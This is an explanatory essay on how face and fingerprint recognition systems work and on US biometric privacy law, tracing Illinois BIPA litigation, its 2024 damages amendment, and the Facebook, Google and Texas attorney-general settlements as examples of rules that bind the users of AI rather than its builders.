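# What biometric privacy lawsuits and facial recognition bans show about controlling the users of AI

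## How biometric systems work and whom the rules bind

Biometric systems recognize people by measuring their bodies. Examples include fingerprint readers on office doors, voice checks at banks and cameras that pick faces out of a crowd. A measurement that can single out one person is called a biometric identifier. Over the past two decades, many American employers, shops, police departments and phone makers have adopted these systems. Illinois passed the first state law on them in 2008. Other states, federal regulators and several cities have since added rules, most of which apply to whoever uses the technology rather than to how engineers build it.

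Face recognition has caused the most argument, because it works at a distance on people who do nothing to take part.

### From photograph to faceprint

The software first finds the face in a picture and adjusts it to a standard size and position. A neural network, which is a program that learns its behavior from examples, then converts the image into a list of numbers, often a few hundred. This list is the faceprint, which engineers call a "template" or "embedding." Developers train the network on large collections of labeled photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. They don't assign meanings to individual numbers, such as the width of the nose or the gap between the eyes.

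Software can compare two faceprints, which are lists of numbers, by treating each as a point in space and measuring the distance between them. In an invented example with only three numbers per faceprint, A is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), B is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and C is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). The distance between two faceprints is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. A and B are 0.14 apart, while A and C are 0.97 apart, so A and B probably show the same person and C shows somebody else. Many products instead report a similarity score, which rises as the distance falls. Fingerprint and voice systems follow the same pattern with their own measurements.

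The threshold is how similar two biometric samples must be for a system to count them as a match. According to *Face Recognition*, a talk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy, so the developer does not have the final say (Grother, 2026). A strict threshold rejects more people whom the system should recognize, while a loose one wrongly matches more strangers who look alike. NIST adds that a system usually applies one fixed threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust to the person in the photograph.

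### Checking a claim and searching for a name

Biometric systems use the same comparison for two different purposes. One is verification, or one-to-one matching. When a traveler holds a passport up to a gate, the software compares her live face with the single photograph in the document and accepts or rejects her claim to be that person. She has said who she is and generally knows that she is being checked.

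In face identification, an operator takes a photograph of an unknown person and compares it with every face in a database, which may hold a few hundred people or many millions. The person does not have to claim an identity or know about the photograph or the search.

A 2021 NIST report further divides identification by whether the operator expects to find the person in the database. An employer whose office door recognizes staff expects everyone who approaches to be in it, while a casino looking for compulsive gamblers presumes that a visitor is not. This difference determines who bears the errors. Almost no one who passes a watchlist camera is on the list, and the only error the system can make about people who aren't on it is to match them with someone who is.

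Operators also differ in what they ask the search to return. Some want only the matches above a threshold. Others, typically investigators, ask for a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight closest faces, however poor the resemblance. Grother points out that if the wanted person is not in the database, the software still returns eight faces, so its false alarm rate is 100%, and a human reviewer must reject all eight to avoid a misidentification. People are bad at this, and Grother rates software far above them at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, untrained or short of time.

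A bigger database makes the reviewer's job harder still. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews the research on database size and reports a consistent pattern in which the highest-scoring wrong candidate looks more like the person in the photograph as the database grows, while the scores of true matches barely change.

### Small error rates and large numbers

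Face recognition software has become very accurate. NIST runs a continuing public test of algorithms that developers submit, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade report, covers one round of the results. The algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 missed 1.08% of the pairs of border photographs that showed the same person, with the threshold set to allow one false match in every million comparisons of different people. The leaders missed fewer. In August, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between suppliers were narrowing in database searches too.

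Video of people who are not posing is harder, though the gains there are larger. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. The best miss rate fell from 35% to 5% for concourse footage searched against a database of 48,000 people, and from 26% to 1% for footage of a public space. For news footage, where celebrities often turn away from the camera, the best miss rate was still 20% in 2024.

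Even a false match rate of one in a million can produce false matches every day when software compares many people with a long list. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats. The software compares each visitor with all 500, so the chance that an honest visitor matches someone on the list is about 500 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit each day, the casino should expect five false matches a day. If the system also catches one real cheat that day, five of the six people the guards stop will have done nothing wrong.

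If a database holds *N* people and the false match rate is *f*, a search for someone who is not in it has a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* chance of producing at least one false match. This is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. With a false match rate of one in a million and a database of a million faces, the chance is 63%. Grother notes that some algorithms instead keep this chance roughly constant as the database grows. With the others, operators usually raise the match threshold, which causes more missed matches.

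The false match rate also varies between demographic groups. Grother tested a 2023 algorithm from the developer Innovatrics at a single threshold that should have produced about three false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 among men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, about 1 in 200 among women aged 20 or younger born in Kenya, and about 1 in 72 among women over 65 born in Nigeria. That algorithm is older, and suppliers differ a good deal, but Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, found that demographic differences remained in September despite the general rise in accuracy.

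The number of false matches also depends on who is in the database. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from a second. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between people in the first group, 1 in 10 million between people in the second, and zero across the groups. If 1,000 people from each group who are not in the database are searched against it, the first group gets 200 false matches and the second gets 8, even though the second makes up four-fifths of the database.

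Grother condenses this into a product of three factors: who gets searched, how often members of each group falsely match one another, and who is in the database. The operator fully controls who gets searched and who is in the database. The false match rate depends on the algorithm, which the developer built, and on the threshold, which the operator sets. This is a fair technical reason for aiming rules at operators. Even with an excellent algorithm, a carelessly compiled watchlist can send guards after innocent customers, and testing the algorithm alone would not reveal the problem.

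A person whom a stranger's camera correctly identifies without her knowledge may object as strongly as one whom it mistakes for a thief. Better software reduces mistaken identifications but makes it easier to identify people without their knowledge. Hom and colleagues found that the best systems could recognize cooperative subjects from 300 meters away.

### Developer, deployer and third party

Most of these disputes involve three parties. The developer, or supplier, builds the system or sells access to it. The deployer is the company, agency or person that uses it on others. The third party is the person it is used on, who neither bought nor chose to use it.

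The line between developer and deployer is not always clear. One company can be both, as when a social network runs its own software on its members' photographs. A supplier may also keep the database and run each search for its customers, which makes it hard to separate selling the system from using it. Deployers also have many suppliers to choose from. In September 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) described a "mystery" American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, suddenly ranking high in NIST's tests of database searches. A rule that drives one supplier out of the market may therefore leave its customers with many others.

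Third parties also differ, chiefly in whether they have any dealings with the deployer. A warehouse worker whose employer replaces the punch clock with a fingerprint scanner may have little choice about using it, but she knows that it exists and who runs it. Her employer can give her a consent form, and if it doesn't, she knows whom to sue. When a man walks past a shop that uses facial recognition, the software computes his faceprint, compares it with a watchlist and perhaps discards it, all in a second or so. He has signed nothing and may never learn that it happened, and even if he suspects it, he would struggle to prove it.

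The third kind of person is the one whose photograph is in the database. She may never have been near the shop. If the system falsely matches the man at the door to her picture, the error can affect both of them, since the shop may then have a record that she was there.

### The kinds of rule

Deployment-level rules are laws, orders and settlements that govern who may use a capability and how. American law has produced several kinds, which differ most in who can initiate them.

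A consent statute requires a company to inform people and get their agreement before it collects their biometric identifiers. Some of these laws include a private right of action, which lets affected people sue without waiting for a government agency. The Illinois statute, the main example, also provides statutory damages, a sum fixed by law for each violation, so plaintiffs need not show that they lost money. Few people would hire a lawyer over one fingerprint scan, but a class action lets one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and the result binds everyone in the group who does not opt out. A modest sum for each employee or user can then add up to a large liability. Because the violation is the failure to get consent, a company cannot defend itself by showing that its matches were accurate.

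Other statutes, such as Texas's, leave enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The attorney general can investigate a practice that no individual has discovered, which should help passers-by. But enforcement then depends on one office having the staff and the inclination to act, and any money recovered goes to the state.

Regulators can act without a biometric statute. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, may investigate a company and end the case with a consent order, whose terms the company accepts and must then obey. The order can cover details from the casino example, such as testing, thresholds and staff training. It binds only that company, usually for a term of years, though competitors may learn from it.

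A city ban, by contrast, is an ordinance that forbids the city's own departments, above all the police, from using face recognition. A few councils have gone further and restricted private businesses too. People on the street do not have to sign or prove anything for a ban to apply. Its weakness is that the council has no authority over the county sheriff, the state police or federal agencies working on the same streets.

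Finally, many lawsuits end in a negotiated settlement, and the parties can agree on terms that no statute requires, such as what police must do before they arrest someone suggested by a face search. Plaintiffs often want an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, which a court can enforce by punishing violators for contempt. An injunction can matter more to a third party than damages for past scans because it governs future ones.

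All of these rules leave the capability itself in existence. A deployer can respond by switching the system off, but it can also collect signatures or pay and keep the system running, or hand the photograph to a body the rule does not cover. Only switching the system off reliably protects the passer-by. The question for each case is therefore whether a rule that binds the user of a capability stops that capability from being used against third parties. The answer also bears on the wider debate over whether to regulate AI models or their uses.

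## Fingerprint time clocks and the Illinois right to sue

Most lawsuits over biometric consent have come from workplaces, often over fingerprint time clocks, which employers like partly because they stop workers from punching in for absent friends. Unlike a passer-by, a worker who uses one of these clocks knows whom to sue, so she should be among the easiest people to protect by law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) lets her sue an employer that scans her finger without first getting her written consent. Lawyers have filed thousands of class actions under it.

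### What the Act requires

*BIPA*, an essay by the law professor Hartzog, traces the Illinois act with those initials to the bankruptcy of a well-known fingerprint-scanning business. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, without questions or discussion. In their findings, the legislators wrote that a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a finger. They had payments in mind, and mentioned finger scanners at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. The Act mentions employment only once, in a definition.

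The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a private entity collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once its original purpose has ended, or within three years of the entity's last dealings with the person, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it. It may share the data only with consent or in a few listed situations, such as in response to a warrant, and must guard it at least as carefully as its other sensitive records.

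In Illinois, a valid release includes one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment," so an employer that uses fingerprint time clocks may turn away an applicant who refuses to sign. Hartzog cites a New York labor law that forbids employers to make fingerprinting a condition of a job. Illinois gave workers the weaker right to know what the employer is doing and to have a signed record of it.

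Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. The winner may recover $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, or actual losses if they are greater, plus lawyers' fees. A court can also issue an injunction. The Act does not assign enforcement to any agency.

### Who is exempt

The Act applies only to private entities, not to state or local agencies, so an Illinois police department can compute and store faceprints without asking anyone. It also exempts information that a health care provider captures from a patient, and financial institutions subject to federal financial privacy rules. The financial exemption is odd because the legislators who wrote the law were worried about payments.

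The Act exempts government contractors "when working for" a state or local agency. From 2013 to 2021, Union Pacific, the freight railroad, used fingerprint scans to check the identity of truck drivers entering its Illinois yards. When drivers sued, the railroad argued that its government contracts during those years exempted it from the Act entirely. In *Payton v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois examined the contracts, which included one for running commuter trains and another for improving a railroad crossing in Steeleville, more than 300 miles from the Chicago yards. Judge Jorge Alonso found it absurd that fixing a crossing there could excuse the railroad from getting truckers' consent in Chicago. He reasoned that legislators would have left out the words "when working for" if they had wanted to exempt every contractor.

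The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed on September 30, 2026. Bilyk (2026) reported in *Truck drivers' class action against Union Pacific proceeds* that Judge Frank Easterbrook saw only two possible readings, "during the time" of government work and "in the course of" it. Illinois appellate judges had unanimously preferred the narrower reading, and he expected the state's supreme court to do the same.

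The exemption still protects a contractor whose scanning is part of the government job. Alonso discussed a 2022 state appellate decision about Navy Pier, a Chicago attraction that a public authority owns and a separate organization runs. The organization collected employees' biometric data as they clocked in and out, and the court held it exempt because its agreement with the authority included hiring and managing the pier's staff. Two people using identical clocks can therefore have different rights depending on whose work their employer is doing. Alonso left open whether Union Pacific's subcontracts for federal agencies might count.

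### Six Flags and the missing paperwork

For years it was unclear whether a person could sue over a missing consent form alone. The case that settled the question began in 2014, when Stacy Rosenbach bought her 14-year-old son Alexander a season pass to the Six Flags amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois. He went to collect it on a school trip, and the park scanned his thumb. When his mother later asked for the paperwork, he told her there was none, because the park did "it all by fingerprint now." According to her complaint, nobody had told either of them how long Six Flags would keep the print, and the company still had it although Alexander never went back.

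Rosenbach did not claim that anyone had stolen or misused her son's fingerprint. An appellate court ruled that a "technical" violation without further injury gave him no right to sue. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that a person is "aggrieved" when someone violates her legal rights, even if she suffers no other harm. The justices reasoned that the Act gives people the power to refuse a scan, and a company that scans without first getting consent takes that power away. They also noted that private suits were the Act's only means of enforcement. Requiring victims to wait for an injury would defeat a law meant to prevent injuries that can't be undone.

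This reasoning is stronger for a theme park visitor than for an employee, because a parent who dislikes the scanner can skip the season pass, but a worker may have to find another job.

### Five years and every scan

The next dispute was about time limits. Jorome Tims sued his former employer, Black Horse Carriers, over a fingerprint time clock. He alleged the company had no public retention policy, had not obtained his consent and had shared his data with others. Black Horse argued that he had sued too late under a one-year limit on suits over the "publication" of private matters. A lower court applied one year to some parts of the Act and five years to others, which neither side wanted. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court applied the five-year limit to every claim under the Act (*Tims v. Black Horse Carriers, Inc*, 2023).

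Two weeks later the same court decided the White Castle case, in which a question of timing put enormous sums at stake. According to Midpage's case summary, *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), Latrina Cothron had worked for the hamburger chain since 2004 and had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use company computers. An outside vendor checked the prints. She alleged that White Castle did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the Act took effect.

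White Castle replied that she had lost control of her fingerprint only once, at the first scan after the Act took effect, and had therefore sued too late. The court held, by four votes to three, that a claim arises each time a company scans a print or sends it to someone else without consent, so her claims over recent scans were still in time.

That saved Cothron's suit, but the Act also awards damages "for each violation." An employee who scans her finger when she arrives, leaves for lunch, returns and goes home makes 1,000 scans in 250 working days. Her damages for that year would be $1 million at $1,000 per scan, or $5 million at $5,000 per scan. Over the five years that Tims allows, they would total $5 million to $25 million.

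White Castle estimated that damages might exceed $17 billion for a class of up to 9,500 current and former workers, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023). That is about $1.8 million per worker, though the suit did not show that anyone had misused their fingerprints. The majority said that courts appeared to have discretion over how much to award, and that nothing in the Act suggested legislators wanted to bankrupt companies. It left any change in the law to the legislature. Justice David Overstreet, one of three dissenters, dissented again when the court declined to rehear the case that July. *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), a digest of his opinion from the business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation, describes the opinion's topic as the "erroneous construction" of the Act.

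### The $228 million verdict against BNSF

The only major jury trial was against another railroad. In *Rogers v. BNSF Railway*, truck drivers sued over fingerprint scans at the gates of BNSF's Illinois yards. BNSF blamed Remprex, the contractor that ran the gate equipment. In October 2022 a federal jury in Chicago found BNSF liable anyway and counted 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver in the class. Judge Matthew Kennelly multiplied that number by $5,000 and entered judgment for $228 million.

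The White Castle ruling, four months after the verdict, exposed BNSF to findings of many violations per driver, but it also described damages as discretionary. Kennelly relied on that discretion in June 2023, when he threw out the $228 million and ordered a new trial on damages alone. BNSF and the drivers settled for $75 million before that trial took place. That is about a third of the original award, and roughly $1,640 per driver before lawyers' fees. Even though the jury had found reckless or intentional conduct, the settlement per driver was much closer to the Act's lower damages figure than to its higher one.

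### One recovery per person

The legislature amended the law in 2024 at the court's invitation. The amendment, in force since August 2 of that year, treats repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same method as a single violation, with "at most, one recovery." A similar rule applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient. The amendment also allows consent by electronic signature, so an employer can collect a release on a screen.

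The change in possible damages is very large. The middle column of the table shows damages if every scan is a separate violation, and the last column shows them if each person can recover only once for collection.

| Who was scanned | Every scan counts | One recovery each |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, 1,000 scans in a year | $1 million to $5 million | $1,000 to $5,000 |
| One truck driver, about 1,500 scans | $1.5 million to $7.5 million | $1,000 to $5,000 |
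| White Castle, up to 9,500 workers | Over $17 billion, by the company's estimate | $9.5 million to $47.5 million |

A plaintiff might get more than the last column shows. The amendment covers collection and disclosure in separate clauses, so a worker whose employer collected her fingerprint and sent it to a vendor, both without consent, could seek damages for each. The amendment does not address the duty to publish a retention policy.

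The truck driver in the table is Reginald Clay, who said that Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. His suit was already pending when the amendment took effect, and the amendment does not specify whether it covers such suits. Several trial judges had decided that it does not cover them. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit reversed three of those decisions in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

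The answer depended on an Illinois rule. If the legislature doesn't say when a change in the law applies, a change to people's rights and duties covers only later conduct, but a change in procedure also covers pending cases. Illinois courts treat changes in remedies as procedure. The judges pointed out that legislators had amended only the part of the Act on remedies, not the part that sets out companies' duties. The words "at most" also suggested that plaintiffs had never had a guaranteed sum to lose.

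Clay and the other plaintiffs argued that the amendment was substantive rather than procedural because it removed the financial incentive for companies to stop violating the Act. The court did not deny this effect, but answered that every change in damages alters behavior outside the courtroom, so the plaintiffs' argument would make all such changes substantive, contrary to long-standing Illinois law. This answer is legally sound, but it leaves open whether the amended Act still deters violations.

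The ruling is a federal court's prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and state judges do not have to follow it. *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (Sidley, 2026) concludes that the ruling ends per-scan damages in federal cases within the circuit, but warns clients that large classes could still produce substantial awards. *Judge clears tracks for trucker class action against Union Pacific* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that in another suit against the railroad, pending since 2020, Judge LaShonda Hunt certified a class of potentially more than 22,000 drivers in August 2026. At one recovery each, the drivers could claim between $22 million and $110 million in total. Hunt also rejected Union Pacific's argument that its scans weren't fingerprints because they would not meet the state police's standards for criminal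 investigations. She looked instead at whether the railroad or its vendors could use the scans to identify a driver.

### Suits filed and money paid

The number of suits rose as the stakes grew, then fell sharply. Legal Newsline (2026), whose coverage is sympathetic to defendants, published counts from Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies in class actions. Plaintiffs filed fewer than 60 suits under the Act in 2017. They filed more than 300 every year from 2019 to 2024, including 362 in 2022, 417 in 2023 and 427 in 2024. In 2025 they filed 150, a drop of about 65%. Reuters separately counted nearly 2,000 suits between 2017 and February 2023, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023).

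Settlements shrank less. Duane Morris put them at more than $206 million in 2024 and $136.6 million in 2025, a fall of 34%.

The firm attributes most of the decline to the amendment, and the timing fits. But the settlement figures are weak evidence, because other privacy class action settlements nationwide fell even further that year, by about 60%. The drop in new suits is stronger evidence. It also came before the *Clay* ruling, while plaintiffs could still hope for per-scan damages on older scans, so new suits may fall again in 2026. Legal experts surveyed at midyear for Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) expected *Clay* to lower settlement values.

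Recent settlements pay each person a modest but not trivial amount. In October, Aljets (2026), in *ITS Technologies & Logistics settles biometric privacy class action for $925,000*, reported that people who had used the company's biometric time clock in Illinois could claim about $964 each. That is close to the Act's $1,000 for a negligent violation and more than many class members get in other consumer settlements.

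### The complaint about paperwork

Businesses' main complaint is that these suits punish missing forms rather than harm, and it has considerable merit. Legal Newsline reports that the overwhelming majority of suits are against employers, typically for scanning workers without written consent or the required notices. The workers knew they were putting a finger on a scanner. Most of these cases do not involve a thief, a data breach or a false match. A signed form would have made many of these scans lawful, and since employers can make signing a condition of the job, the workers would probably have ended up using the same clock.

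Legal Newsline cites a 2023 report from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that put plaintiffs' lawyers' fees in these suits at an average of $11.5 million per case. A few huge settlements with technology companies such as Facebook probably pull that average up, so it is a poor guide to fees in the typical time clock suit.

Hartzog defends the Act on the ground that privacy harm is hard to prove. A person whose data leaks may not find out for years, and even then she can rarely prove which company was responsible. If courts demand proof of financial loss, hardly anyone can sue, and companies have little reason to take care. A fixed sum avoids this problem by tying the penalty to whether the company asked for consent, which a court can check. He also doubts that attorneys general can extract fines large enough to deter companies, and thinks regulators are more open to political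 pressure than plaintiffs are. He wrote before Texas's attorney general won large settlements under that state's biometric law.

The complaint that the Act is about paperwork also overlooks some of its protections. The Act requires companies to delete fingerprints they no longer need, bans selling them and limits sharing them. The duty to delete matters in cases like Alexander Rosenbach's, where Six Flags allegedly kept a child's thumbprint long after it had any use for it. Companies must also write down how long they will keep prints, which forces them to decide. But a worker who would have willingly signed a consent form gains little besides money from a lawsuit over the missing signature.

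The critics were right to oppose damages for every scan, because the thousandth scan of a finger gives an employer nothing it did not get from the first. The $17 billion White Castle could have owed was unrelated to what its workers lost.

The Act can still deter violations without per-scan damages. Under the amended Act, an employer with 100 workers and no consent forms risks $100,000 if it was negligent and $500,000 if it was reckless, plus the other side's legal fees. Even if the chance of a suit is only one in a hundred, the expected cost is $10 to $50 per worker, before fees. An electronic consent form costs less than that, so a careful employer still has good reason to ask for consent.

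The weak point in this calculation is the chance of a suit. The law firm Duane Morris wrote that plaintiffs' lawyers had turned from the Act toward "potentially more lucrative statutory schemes." Critics can take this as proof that the lawyers were motivated by money. It also means that enforcement depends on how much lawyers can earn, because no one else enforces the Act. If they lose interest in small employers, those employers may stop worrying about the form.

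### What employers changed

The case for fixed damages rests on the claim that they made companies ask for consent, but the amounts alone did not do so. The $1,000 and $5,000 figures were in the Act from the start, yet, on the plaintiffs' accounts, White Castle went without consent for a decade, Six Flags was scanning visitors' fingers without it in 2014, and Union Pacific opened its fingerprint gates in 2013. Suits were rare until the second half of the 2010s. Employers more likely changed their behavior because lawyers became willing to use the Act than because of its text alone.

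Some companies changed their practices around then. According to Cothron's complaint, White Castle began asking for consent in 2018, as suits were multiplying. Union Pacific stopped relying on its fingerprint gates in 2021, the year after drivers sued. Both dates fit Hartzog's argument that private suits changed companies' behavior where other enforcement had not, but neither proves it. White Castle may have had other reasons to update its forms, and the railroad may have been replacing an old system. Hartzog's leading example is Clearview AI, a face search company rather than an employer, which ended its private contracts in Illinois and cited the Act as the reason.

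The drop in filings in 2025 could mean that most employers now have proper consent forms, or that lawyers see less profit in suing those that don't. Finding out how much each explains the drop would take a survey of employers' consent practices before and after the wave of suits. The right to sue probably got many large employers to ask for signatures, but it did much less to give workers a real choice about using the scanner.

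Even that success depended on the employer's ability to reach the people it scanned. The court in the Six Flags case wrote that compliance "should not be difficult." Law professor Eric Goldman objected in his blog post *Illinois Supreme Court Authorizes Biometric Lawsuits Without Any Allegation of Harm* (2019) that the justices had no evidence for this. He suggested that getting consent from both a child and a parent at a park gate might be awkward. He thought getting consent was effectively impossible for an online service that scans faces in its users' photographs, because many of the people in the pictures have no dealings with the service.

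## Photo tagging by Facebook and Google in Illinois and Texas

Facebook ran the kind of service Goldman had in mind. In 2010 it introduced Tag Suggestions, which guessed who was in an uploaded photo so that the person posting it could label, or "tag," friends with a click. The photos could include people who had never joined Facebook.

When a member uploaded a photo, the software computed a faceprint for each face in it. According to *Patel v. Facebook, Inc*, a law journal note, it then compared each one with the stored faceprints, or "templates," of members whom friends had tagged in more than one photo and who had not opted out. If a face was close enough to a template, Facebook suggested the name. If nothing matched, it deleted the new faceprint, the law firm Mintz (2024) explains. The software therefore had to measure even the faces of people who had no template. The Texas Attorney General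 later alleged that Facebook had done this to virtually every face in uploaded photographs for more than a decade.

### The $650 million settlement

Facebook members in Illinois sued the company in 2015 under the state's consent law. Facebook argued that its user agreement put disputes under California law and that the members had suffered no real injury. Judge James Donato rejected both arguments. In 2019 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, agreed with him about the injury. The US Supreme Court then declined to take the case.

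With a trial approaching, the two sides agreed to settle for $550 million, but Donato refused to approve the deal. His final order, *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts his objections. He was troubled by the discount on the statutory damages, by how many other claims class members were giving up, and by how little Facebook seemed to have to change. Facebook then added $100 million and committed to turning off face recognition for every user who had not agreed to it and deleting the templates of class members who did not give express consent. A Facebook product manager testified that the new default would apply worldwide.

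By December 2020, 1,571,608 people had filed claims, about 22% of an estimated 6.9 million class members. Donato compared this with the 4% to 9% typical of consumer class actions. He expected each claimant to get at least $345. Engadget's *Facebook issues $397 checks to Illinois residents as part of class-action lawsuit* reported the size of the first checks. Nearly 110,000 people did not cash theirs, so the lawyers sent everyone else another $30.61, according to Edelson (2023), one of the firms that brought the suit. This brought the total to about $428 each.

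The payment to each claimant was good for a privacy suit, but it depended on most people not claiming. If all 6.9 million had claimed, each would have received roughly $80. At the Act's $1,000 for a negligent violation, Facebook could have owed $6.9 billion, and it paid about 9% of that. Donato thought the discount was fair because a jury might have sided with Facebook on several points, including whether the Act applied to servers outside Illinois and whether the software scanned "face geometry".

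The lawyers asked for $110 million, which Donato calculated as $3,654 an hour. He cut the fee to $97.5 million, or 15% of the fund. They still earned about $3,240 an hour, on a case in which they might have earned nothing.

### People without an account

The class consisted of Facebook users in Illinois for whom the company had created and stored a face template. It left out people who never used Facebook but appeared in other people's pictures, and they had the least say in the matter.

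Clayton Zellmer, one of them, sued Facebook under the Illinois Act after his friends uploaded photos of him. The Ninth Circuit ruled against him in June 2024, according to the law firm Hunton. Eric Goldman's blog post *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024) quotes the court's reasoning. Facebook's software computed a set of numbers, which the company called a "face signature," from a new photo. The numbers existed for a tiny fraction of a second, and nobody could work back from them to a person. The judges concluded that the Act did not cover face signatures because they could not identify anyone. The trial judge had relied on a different ground, that Facebook could not practically get consent from everyone in its users' photos, but the appeals court declined to adopt it.

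The ruling makes some sense, because a number that is deleted immediately can't leak. But it does little for people who walk past a shop camera, since the software may also compare each faceprint with a list and then discard it. If other courts follow the ruling, the Act will give more protection to people a system recognizes than to people whose faces it checks without finding a match. Illinois state courts are free to disagree.

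### Why Facebook shut the system down

In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion templates. Pesenti (2021), the company's vice president of artificial intelligence, explained the decision in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*. He cited "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules from regulators, and did not mention the lawsuit.

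Still, the timing suggests that the suit mattered. Donato had approved the $650 million settlement over this feature about eight months earlier. Pesenti's complaint about unclear rules is also a little odd, because Facebook had spent six years litigating a fairly specific one.

The settlement did not require Facebook to shut down facial recognition. It let the company keep recognizing anyone who agreed, and more than a third of its daily users had opted in. Facebook gave up a feature it could lawfully have offered to hundreds of millions of people, most of them outside Illinois. The lawsuit directly caused the change to opt-in and the deletion of many Illinois users' face templates. It was probably one of several causes of the shutdown, along with bad publicity and worry about how police and governments were using the technology.

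I infer another reason for the shutdown from how the system worked, though Pesenti did not give it. Even an opt-in system has to check every face in a photo against the list of people who opted in. In 2021 no appeals court had yet decided whether that violated the rights of people like Zellmer, so consent from members could not remove the legal risk. Whatever the motive, the shutdown did more for non-members than the settlement had, because it also ended the checking of their faces.

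It also cost something. Facebook's automatic descriptions for blind users had named people in about 4% of photos, and they stopped doing so.

### Texas and its unused statute

Texas has had a similar law since 2009. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* forbids capturing a person's biometric identifier for a commercial purpose without first informing them and getting their consent, which need not be in writing. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, five times the Illinois maximum. Only the attorney general can seek it, and none did for about 13 years.

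Ken Paxton filed the first suit in February 2022 against Meta, Facebook's parent company. The suit covered people without accounts as well as members, according to McKool Smith, one of two private law firms serving as co-counsel for Texas. Texas alleged that Facebook had captured biometric identifiers "billions of times." Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the two sides settled in May 2024, weeks before trial. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Conduit Street's *Meta Agrees to Pay $1.4B to Texas in Facial Recognition Settlement* (2024) lists payments of $500 million up front and $225 million a year through 2028.

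Paxton also sued Google in 2022 over faceprints and voiceprints from Google Photos, its voice assistant and a Nest home device, and separately over location tracking and private browsing. Bloomberg Government's *Google to pay Texas $1.4B to end privacy cases* (2025) reported that Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion to end both suits, although it had won lower court rulings in both earlier that year. The settlement was a single sum, so it is impossible to tell how much was for biometrics. The Texas Tribune's *Ken Paxton says Google will pay Texas $1.4 billion* (2025) reported that Google called the suits "old claims" about policies it had changed long ago, and said the preliminary deal did not require it to change any products.

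### Private suits and the attorney general

Google also faced a case in Illinois over a Google Photos tool that grouped the pictures in a user's private account by face. Unlike Facebook's tags, the groups were not public. Google settled for $100 million, and Fox 32 Chicago's *Google lawsuit settlement payment* reports that more than 687,000 claimants received $95 each.

| Settlement | Sued | Settlement reached or approved | Amount | Who got the money |
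|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Illinois | 2015 | 2021 | $650 million | Users who claimed, about $428 each |
| Google Photos, Illinois | 2016 | 2022 | $100 million | Users who claimed, $95 each |
| Meta, Texas | 2022 | 2024 | $1.4 billion | The state |
| Google, Texas | 2022 | 2025 | $1.375 billion, including the location suit | The state |

Texas's case against Meta took a little over two years, while the Illinois users' case took almost six. The Illinois users had to establish that they could sue in federal court and as a class, and a state attorney general faces neither obstacle. But Texas was slower when measured from the launch of Tag Suggestions. The Illinois users sued within five years of the launch, while Texas took more than eleven, and Facebook had already closed the system by then. Paxton's office nevertheless described the settlement as stopping the practice.

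Texas won more money in total than Illinois, but it has about two and a half times as many residents, so the Facebook settlements were worth roughly the same per resident. Hartzog's doubt that attorneys general could extract large fines looks wrong after these cases, but the 13 years in which Texas did not enforce its law support his worry about relying on them.

The Texans whose faces Facebook had scanned received no payments. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Paxton's office would not say whether the money would go into the state's general fund.

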